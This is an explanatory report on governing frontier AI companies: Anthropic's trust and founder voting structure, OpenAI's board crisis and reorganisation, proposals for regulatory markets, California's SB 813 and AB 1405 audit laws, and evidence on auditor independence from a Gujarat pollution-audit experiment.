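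Anthropic's seven founders hold a much larger share of the votes than of the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven own roughly 10% between them. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company between them and at least 50.1% of the general vote. This is empty voting, like Perry's at Mylan, except that Anthropic has told investors about it in advance.

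A majority of the founders who remain in the holding company decides how to vote the share. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The founders lose control once fewer than three of them have been left for 90 days. If four of the seven left, two of the remaining three could cast 50.1% of the votes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Unlike token holders who delegate their votes, the charities can't take theirs back.

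### How the trust could stop a release

Anthropic's trust has no direct veto over models. According to Popular AI, the filing explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The Wall Street Journal's account, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. To block a model release, the trust would have to act through the directors it elects.

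Suppose the trustees learn of a planned release they consider dangerous, and management refuses to delay it. The four directors the trust elected could outvote the other three and order a delay. If Amodei resisted, they could dismiss him. If the four directors sided with Amodei, the trustees could remove them and elect others.

For most of 2026, directors appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not hold a majority on the company's board. Anthropic announced in April that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had given them one, but Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, which left its appointees with three of the six occupied seats. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive,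 Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would therefore have had the deciding vote if the board had split between the trust's appointees and the other directors.

The trust's majority had lasted less than seven weeks. Nobody took it away, and the trustees could have restored it by filling the vacant seat. But finding a director can take months, and the company may make a release decision within days, before the seat is filled.

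Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might later want to work for the company has a reason to avoid a fight with its management, even if they own no shares.

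The trustees also need to know what is happening and understand the risks. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The filing says the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but its four current members are known for their work in global health, national security, central banking and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees like these could judge whether management is being honest with them, but would probably need outside experts to judge whether a safety test was any good.

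### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's share does not expire, but others can change the trust's powers. When Anthropic first described the arrangement in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it said that most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but that a "failsafe" would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders make changes without that agreement.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In October 2026, loops could still only infer that the trust agreement contained such a mechanism. The charter allowed the trust's special stock to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock.

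The trust agreement and the founders' agreement are now public as exhibits to the filing. Mowshowitz reads them as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Neither the founders nor outside investors can overrule it alone.

The employees therefore matter a great deal. Many own shares that could rise with a successful release, though some joined because of the company's stated commitment to safety. They also know more about the models than any trustee does. They could protect the trust from the founders or help the founders defeat it. Employees who join a rival lose their Class E stock, Rijo reports, which keeps a competitor's staff from voting.

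Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the founders' share lapses, because the trust would still elect most of the board and no other single holder would have a built-in majority.

### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board once had more complete formal control than Anthropic's trust has now. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and investors had no vote on the nonprofit's directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power but had no board seat.

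On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no public examples. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned in protest. Three days later, Microsoft said that both men would join it to lead a new research team.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Besides loyalty, the employees had a financial reason to sign. Investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

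Altman was chief executive again within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Those directors gave way because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff, while its former employees built similar models at Microsoft. Nobody had outvoted them, and no court had found that they exceeded their powers. A board's power to dismiss is of little use if the company can't survive the dismissal. Microsoft didn't need a vote because its job offer gave it more influence than a board seat could have.

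Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence about vetoes over particular models, because the dispute was about his conduct. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Employees would have much less reason to revolt over a month's delay to a model, especially if the directors explained the danger. The old board was easy to oppose because it said so little about its reasons. But directors who have seen their predecessors forced out may hesitate to threaten a chief executive with dismissal, and a chief executive who knows that may be slower to accept a delay.

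Anthropic's rules let founders and employees overrule the trust together, so they would not need to threaten to leave. A vote would do less damage than a mass walkout, and it would also make overruling the trust easier, because employees could do it without risking their jobs.

### The conditions of 2025

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could challenge the reorganisation in court because they supervise charities in their states. They used this power to obtain commitments about who would control the company.

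The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, initially held about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation controls the company regardless of the size of its stake, because it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt releases. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. A majority of the Foundation's directors must be independent, and the company must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. California's attorney general obtained similar commitments in a separate agreement.

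Delaware also required OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors may weigh lost revenue against a danger because, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose. The difference could be smaller in practice, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a director who favours a release can usually argue that people will benefit from it.

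The main weakness of OpenAI's arrangement is that nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards when it took effect. If the company's directors made a reckless decision, the Foundation's directors would mostly have to remove themselves from the company's board. Delaware's conditions addressed this only partly, by requiring that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board.

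The committee has at least used some of its influence by formally requesting the two delays its chair testified about. A request is milder than the order the committee is entitled to give, but a company is more likely to agree to a request when it knows an order could follow.

The two companies compare as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | The Foundation appoints all directors |
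| Removal | The trust can remove the directors it elects | The Foundation can remove any director |
| Halting a release | The board can order it, and the trust can act through its directors | The Foundation's safety committee can order it directly |
| Changing the rules | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes |
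| Information | The trust gets advance notice of certain actions | The committee's chair attends company board meetings and receives directors' information |

OpenAI's veto is stronger on paper because a single committee can exercise it with one decision, while Anthropic's needs a willing trust, a full set of directors and a majority among them. But Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the people they supervise, since no founder or executive sits on the trust.

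### Investors who have no votes

Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares, but Anthropic depends on them in other ways. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that the three companies have $269 billion of contracts to supply Anthropic with computing power. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published agreement.

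This gives Google influence over releases even though it has no formal say in them. If Anthropic's directors delayed an important model, revenue might fall short of a target, and the company could lose funding as well as sales. Google would not have to threaten anyone, because the directors could work out the cost from the contract.

The pressure grows with the company's obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at $895.4 billion. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate of $17.0 billion per quarter. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, which requires a steady supply of better models.

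Anthropic could afford a short delay. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Even a delay that wiped out a month's revenue would cost less than $6 billion. A trust that wanted a long pause would have a much harder time, not only because of investors but also because the pause would go against the company's stated strategy. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's filing describes AI that improves AI as central to the business and says the company will lose to rivals without it. He concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

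OpenAI's history shows how funding terms can change a company's governance rules. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if the company did not reorganise by the end of the year. Although SoftBank had no vote on the nonprofit's board, it could make keeping the old structure extremely expensive. The nonprofit's directors had to negotiate with the attorneys general under that deadline.

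### Should people with no financial stake hold the veto?

Token voting rests on the principle that people decide carefully when their own money is at stake. Anthropic's trust reverses that principle, which seems better for a safety veto because its trustees gain nothing from a profitable release and so have no financial reason to accept a danger that falls mainly on other people.

The defence of the founders' share is similar but weaker. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the share was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. If an activist fund bought shares, demanded faster releases and campaigned against the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect, the share would let the founders outvote the fund as long as they agreed with one another.

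But the founders have interests of their own. Kahn mentions reports that the offering could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, each founder would still own shares worth about $5.7 billion after giving away 80%. They have also spent years building the company and competing with OpenAI, which may influence them more than money does. The special share protects their judgement from impatient investors, whether it is cautious or reckless.

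Lichtenberg reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Defenders of founder control can cite this record, but the gap may exist because founders of the most promising companies are better able to demand extra votes. The figures also measure returns to shareholders, which a company can increase by taking risks with other people's safety.

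Critics quoted by Kahn complain that Anthropic's public shareholders will have little say over its direction. That may be an advantage for safety. A more serious complaint is that people who own no shares have no say at all. They can't question a trustee or vote out a founder, and the trustees choose their own successors.

Under Delaware law, shareholders who hold at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares, or $2 million worth if it is listed, can sue over whether its directors balanced profit against its public purpose. People who own no shares can't bring that suit, even if a model has harmed them, and courts give directors considerable freedom in how they balance the two.

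The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments, so it answers to public officials outside the company whom voters can replace. But these officials have small staffs and many other duties, and they may not learn until a model has caused harm that the safety committee should have stopped it.

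## How would a market for AI oversight work, and what has become law?

Most regulators are as short of staff as the attorneys general. A regulatory market is meant to get round this shortage. The government would license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them, so officials could watch a handful of regulators instead of a whole industry. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, released the first version of the plan in December 2019. California's new law on AI auditors adopts part of it but doesn't require AI companies to buy oversight.

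### Who sets the goals and who pays

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) sets out the original plan, in which the government decides what regulation has to achieve. The target can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, work out how to meet it. Each AI company chooses a licensed regulator and pays it under a contract. The contract and the government's authorisation together let the regulator demand data, impose requirements and collect fines. A regulator that fails the government's tests can lose its licence.

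The plan's structure has hardly changed since, but Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, put more weight on democratic accountability. They argue that governments can't write technical rules fast enough and have left the details to standards bodies, where large companies have the most influence. That was harmless for screw threads, but it is a bad way to decide what counts as discrimination by an AI system, because that depends on values as well as engineering. In a regulatory market, governments would settle such questions and leave only the methods to private firms.

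The 2019 version used commercial drones as its main example, while the new version uses the risk that an advanced model could help someone make a biological weapon. A government would announce a deadline for every developer of such models to hire a licensed "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave. An expert panel would license only red teams whose work justifies high confidence that the model gives attackers no significant help. The panel would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine the licensed teams often at first, and add more specific requirements as it learned.

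Private regulators could also work in several countries at once. Each country would set its own targets and license the regulators that met them, so a company could enter several markets under one regulator without those countries having to agree on a single law. Poorer countries could rely on checks that richer ones had already made. But Clark and Hadfield warn that if every government relies on the others, none will spend enough on watching the regulators.

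### Cheaper oversight or laxer oversight?

Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, since the licence sets that standard for all of them. Suppose one regulator charges $10 million to have its staff read a model's records, and a rival wins the business by building software that finds the same problems for $4 million. Hadfield and Clark want this kind of competition because it draws money and engineers into better methods of oversight.

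A third regulator could also charge $4 million, but by skipping half the checks. Its clients would have no reason to object, and some would prefer it. The market works only if the government can tell the second regulator from the third.

The government can probably judge regulators by their results when the harm is car accidents, because accidents are common enough to count. This is much harder for catastrophes. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the first group has a 90% chance of a clean record and the second a 99% chance, so the records will probably look identical even though one group is ten times as dangerous. The government would have to judge the regulators' tests instead, which is why the bioweapons example needs an expert panel. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still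 need their own technical experts, though fewer than if they regulated the companies directly.

The proposal's main defence against lenient regulators is a credible threat to suspend or revoke their licences. It would also cap each regulator's market share if necessary and make it easy for clients to switch. Regulators would have a reason to report rivals that won business by cheating. The government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

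Easy switching keeps regulators efficient, but it also lets a company leave a regulator it finds too strict. A regulator with 1,000 clients of equal size can afford to lose one. If only six companies of equal size build the most advanced models and three regulators share them equally, losing one client costs a regulator half its income. Hadfield and Clark recognise that a market with two or three developers could hardly support competing regulators. This is a serious problem for their bioweapons example, since few companies can afford to train the most capable models.

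They acknowledge that risks remain. They say credit rating agencies failed before the 2008 financial crisis, and the American aviation regulator failed before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, partly because governments did not supervise the bodies they relied on. They write that a regulatory market can't supply the political will to regulate. It could also collapse if legislators responded to an accident by dictating the technical details themselves.

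### Paying regulators to be vigilant

A government could try to keep private regulators honest by the way it pays them. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) tested two payment schemes in a mathematical model. Under "bounty incentives", the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour.

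The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which tend to imitate their more successful peers. A thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a cheap one catches none but saves one unit of cost. Companies race in pairs to bring a product to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster, and a company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see how thorough their regulator is before deciding how to behave.

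The table shows what a regulator earns for each way companies might behave if the government pays 1.2 units. When both companies in a pair are unsafe, the regulator must catch both to keep a vigilant payment.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, cheap | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
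| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a thorough regulator deters companies from cutting corners, which leaves it with nobody to catch and no bounties to collect. Regulators learn to save money by checking less thoroughly, and companies go back to cutting corners. Vigilant pay rewards the regulator for deterring them. In the last row, the thorough regulator keeps its payment because its clients behave, and the low-spending regulator, whose clients cut corners, loses its payment.

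For vigilant pay to work in that case,

payment > extra cost of being thorough ÷ (1 − p²),

where p is the chance that a cheap regulator catches an unsafe company. Here p is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough. If cheap regulators caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

Even vigilant pay doesn't make every regulator thorough. In the first row, where companies are safe regardless, a cheap regulator earns six times as much as a thorough one. Regulators therefore grow complacent after companies have behaved well for a while, which lets unsafe companies return.

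The model also assumes that the government always finds out what a regulator missed. If the government found only a fraction q of these failures, a cheap regulator would keep its payments for the rest, and the payment would have to exceed 1/q. At a payment of 1.2, the government would need to discover more than 83% of missed violations, a higher rate than the thorough regulators' own 60%. Discovery may be easier afterwards, when accidents and whistleblowers provide evidence. A government that found only one failure in five could also compensate by adding a penalty of more than 3.8 units to the lost payment, and losing a valuable licence might be penalty enough.

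Bova and colleagues find that these markets help most when the danger is high and skipping safety work saves little time. When the danger is low and the time saved is large, the market slows useful products, which they call over-regulation. A government that regulated companies directly and was equally good at detecting unsafe behaviour would deter more of it than the market, but would also over-regulate more, because it would keep enforcing where private regulators had given up.

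This apparent advantage of the market depends on whose losses count. In the basic version, the best outcome for society is the one with the highest total payoff to AI companies, which leaves out harm to everyone else. When Bova and colleagues add harm to the public equal to about 20% of the benefit of getting new AI quickly, regulatory markets look much better than no regulation. But over-regulation then matters less, and so does the market's main advantage over a government regulator.

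Bova and colleagues did not model regulatory capture, but they expect that companies allowed to set the price would pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably. They warn that a captured regulator may be worse than none because it makes an unsafe industry look supervised. They hope that a company would find it harder to corrupt many private regulators than a single public one. That may be true, but a company that chooses its own regulator may need to corrupt only one.

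### How California's bill lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 began as an attempt to get AI companies to buy private oversight voluntarily by offering them protection from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI products. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have given near-total immunity from claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

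The immunity would also have covered businesses that used a certified product. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the developer.

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. The bill's checks on certifiers were weak. They would have audited their own independence from the industry. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation but not changed its plan, and would have had to designate at least one organisation.

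The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. An injured person could have overcome that presumption with contrary evidence, and businesses using the product would no longer have been covered. The amendments also called for rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

Even the presumption disappeared when a state commission replaced the attorney general in the plan, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. This had happened by January 2026, when the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) described a bill to create the commission. In the new plan, the private assessors became independent verification organisations (IVOs). By July the commission was also to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety,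 according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The legislature then dropped the commission too and gave a smaller job to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

### What the governor signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for, qualify for and lose IVO status.

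An IVO must be free of control by the company that pays it and must not depend on that company for operations or management. The company may pay "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing a different IVO the next year. Evidence from other audit markets can help to assess that weakness.

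In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose a developer expects injury claims to cost it $50 million a year. The original immunity could have saved nearly all of that, so even an expensive certificate would have been worth buying, and the developer would have preferred the easiest certifier. If an audit now improves the developer's chances in court enough to save 5% of the cost, it is worth $2.5 million. The developer has much less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to hire any auditor, especially since a critical audit might help the people suing it.

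The law lists six matters that the agency's procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation must cover:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

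The 2025 version would also have let the attorney general revoke a designation when a certified product caused significant harm. The enacted law doesn't list such harm as a ground for revocation, though a disaster might well cast doubt on an IVO's competence. California therefore judges IVOs mainly by their conduct, a large departure from Hadfield and Clark's plan, in which a regulator keeps its licence by achieving results that the government has set.

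The agency may also find it hard to spot a lenient IVO. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding that affect its independence, but the law doesn't require it to report its audit findings.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The bill creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Registration is separate from IVO status, which the state reserves for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

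A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have let members of the public report misconduct by auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that this version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Anthropic takes in $10 million in less than an hour and a half at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

Some descriptions of these laws can mislead readers. Fox-Sowell refers to California's "new audit requirements", and GovBuddy's summary of SB 813 still describes the abandoned commission. The main gap in the law is that a voluntary scheme mostly attracts developers who expect to do well, while a developer that has neglected safety can avoid a bad report by not requesting one.

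### Where audits are, or might become, compulsory

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires annual independent audits of major AI developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill that the legislature passed applies to developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor to check that it complies with the law.

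The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Its report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest among its staff. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, while the public gets a summary. But the audit mainly tests compliance, so a developer that faithfully followed a poor safety plan might still receive a good report.

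A federal proposal comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's design. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would judge both whether the developer complied with the law and whether its safety measures were adequate. The Center would review the results, and it could refer cases to the attorney general for enforcement and suspend or revoke an IVO's licence.

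TechNet, a technology trade association quoted by the committee, pointed to efforts in two other states, a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and a proposal for IVOs in Ohio.

The table compares the main schemes. It assumes that developers would pay the auditors they hire in Illinois and under the federal draft.

| Scheme | Mandatory? | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Legal benefit | Who can revoke its status |
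|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's plan | Yes | Company, from a licensed list | Company | None specified | Licensing government |
| SB 813, March 2025 | No | Company, from a designated list | Company | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct | Attorney general |
| SB 813, as enacted | No | Company, from a designated list | Company, at market rates | Audit is relevant in court but not conclusive | Government Operations Agency |
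| Illinois law | Yes, for large developers | Developer | Developer | None described | No licensing described |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, for large developers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | None described | Federal Center |

The developer chooses its own assessor in every scheme in the table. The schemes differ mainly in whether the developer must have one and in what a public authority can do about a bad one.

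### Who wanted the California law, and why

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, meaning that it promoted the bill from outside the legislature, and it also hoped to become a certifier. In 2025 it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified, and that it was one of them. A coalition of consumer and children's groups doubted whether anyone except perhaps Fathom could meet the bill's requirements.

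Fathom's involvement doesn't show that the idea was bad, since an organisation that knows how to assess AI is well placed to advise on a law about such assessments. But under the first version of the bill, Fathom could have sold certificates whose main value came from an immunity created by the bill it sponsored. Removing the immunity considerably reduced this conflict of interest. Fathom continued to sponsor the bill afterwards, which suggests that it wanted more than the immunity.

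Supporters mostly argued that AI changes too quickly for technical rules written into law. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, called the two California bills a "thoughtful and durable framework". It supported having the state set goals for safety and privacy and qualified experts check whether AI systems met them. The final version of SB 813 keeps the experts but doesn't require the state to set goals for AI systems.

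Lawyers for injured consumers opposed the original immunity. They said courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, and should stay free to find those standards too weak. The enacted rule on audits is close to what they wanted. Neither they nor the coalition of consumer and children's groups appeared on the committee's list of opponents in July 2026.

Business groups objected to both the early and later versions. TechNet wanted California to rely on international standards bodies, and feared that conflicting state rules would raise costs without making AI safer. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could understand AI in fields as different as healthcare and transport. Hadfield and Clark would agree that governments lack expertise, but they see the standards bodies TechNet prefers as part of the problem, because the public can't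 hold those bodies to account.

TechNet also complained in 2025 that industry would have too little influence over the certifiers. The enacted law requires the agency to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge will be useful, and rivals may expose one another's weak arguments. But all of these companies benefit if audits are cheap and undemanding, and their engineers will help shape the rules for the companies' auditors.

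Some developers now want compulsory oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the power to block dangerous releases, modeled on aviation regulation. Anthropic also proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that none would depend on a single developer's money.

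California's legislature has repeatedly considered making AI audits compulsory, but as of July 2026 it had not done so. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing profession barely existed and had no agreed standards or discipline for bad auditors. The new registry and the IVO rules could remove that objection. If California then made audits compulsory, its system would look much more like a regulatory market.

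## Do auditors stay independent when the audited company pays them?

California's new law bars AI companies from tying an auditor's fee to the result, but a company can still hire an auditor known for clean reports. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that members of the US House introduced in July 2026 to succeed the Great American AI Act draft, would also typically let developers select and pay their certifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in India that changed how factory auditors got their clients and their pay.

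### How a company can influence its auditor

The choice of auditor matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose two of three auditors would consider a model too dangerous to release, and the third sincerely disagrees. A developer that knows their views will hire the third, and the public will read an honest report that the other two would have refused to sign.

Once an auditor has the job, it may want to keep it. An auditor who cares only about money will report a problem truthfully if

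q × L > r × V,

where q is the chance that somebody exposes a false report, L is what exposure would cost the auditor, r is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing the client, and V is the profit the auditor expects from keeping that client. If a client is worth $5 million in future profit and a critical report makes it 40 percentage points more likely to leave, honesty costs the auditor $2 million. If only one false report in twenty comes to light, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $40 million to deter it from lying. If one in five comes to light, $10 million is enough.

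Even an auditor who takes no fee depends on the AI developer for access, because the records of the developer's internal tests exist only on its own computers. By contrast, anyone can take a water sample downstream of a factory to check for pollution.

Testing AI also takes a lot of computing power, which developers often supply free. The nonprofit evaluator METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. In an older post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, called the organisation "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access as an example. Several companies provided free access for research even when METR was not evaluating their models. At the time, METR also accepted some donations from AI companies' employees, but it no longer does.

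### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in India, has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

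*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly the system worked in practice. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

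The researchers worked with the state regulator on all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
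- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, chosen at random.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the engineers also repeated measurements at some plants in the old system. Auditors there didn't expect this, so the comparison shows how they normally worked. The figures in the first two rows of the table are approximations based on the study's regression estimates.

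| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. They tended to report figures just below the limit, which looked less suspicious than very good ones and saved them from having to measure. The new system cut the overstatement to about 5 points but didn't end false reporting, since auditors still reported far too many particle readings just under the limit.

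Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, so better auditors joining that system can't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them, but the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

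This evidence is weaker than the evidence about reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. The researchers had good reasons to think the most extreme readings were genuine, but when they capped them, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Honest reports also needed a regulator willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of these plants. A developer that receives a bad audit under California's law faces no comparable penalty.

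The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them at once. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. Repeat visits do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win clients, and auditors who are paid more but not checked can still take bribes.

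The inequality above helps explain why the combination worked. Random assignment brought r close to zero because a plant could no longer dismiss its auditor. Repeat visits raised q, and better pay raised L by giving auditors more to lose.

One piece of evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect. Their pollution readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when those payments began in the second year. But all the auditors in the new system started receiving them at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

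### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Companies that issue bonds often pay the agencies that rate those bonds, which creates a similar conflict. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Any difference in the agencies' methods wouldn't easily explain that pattern.

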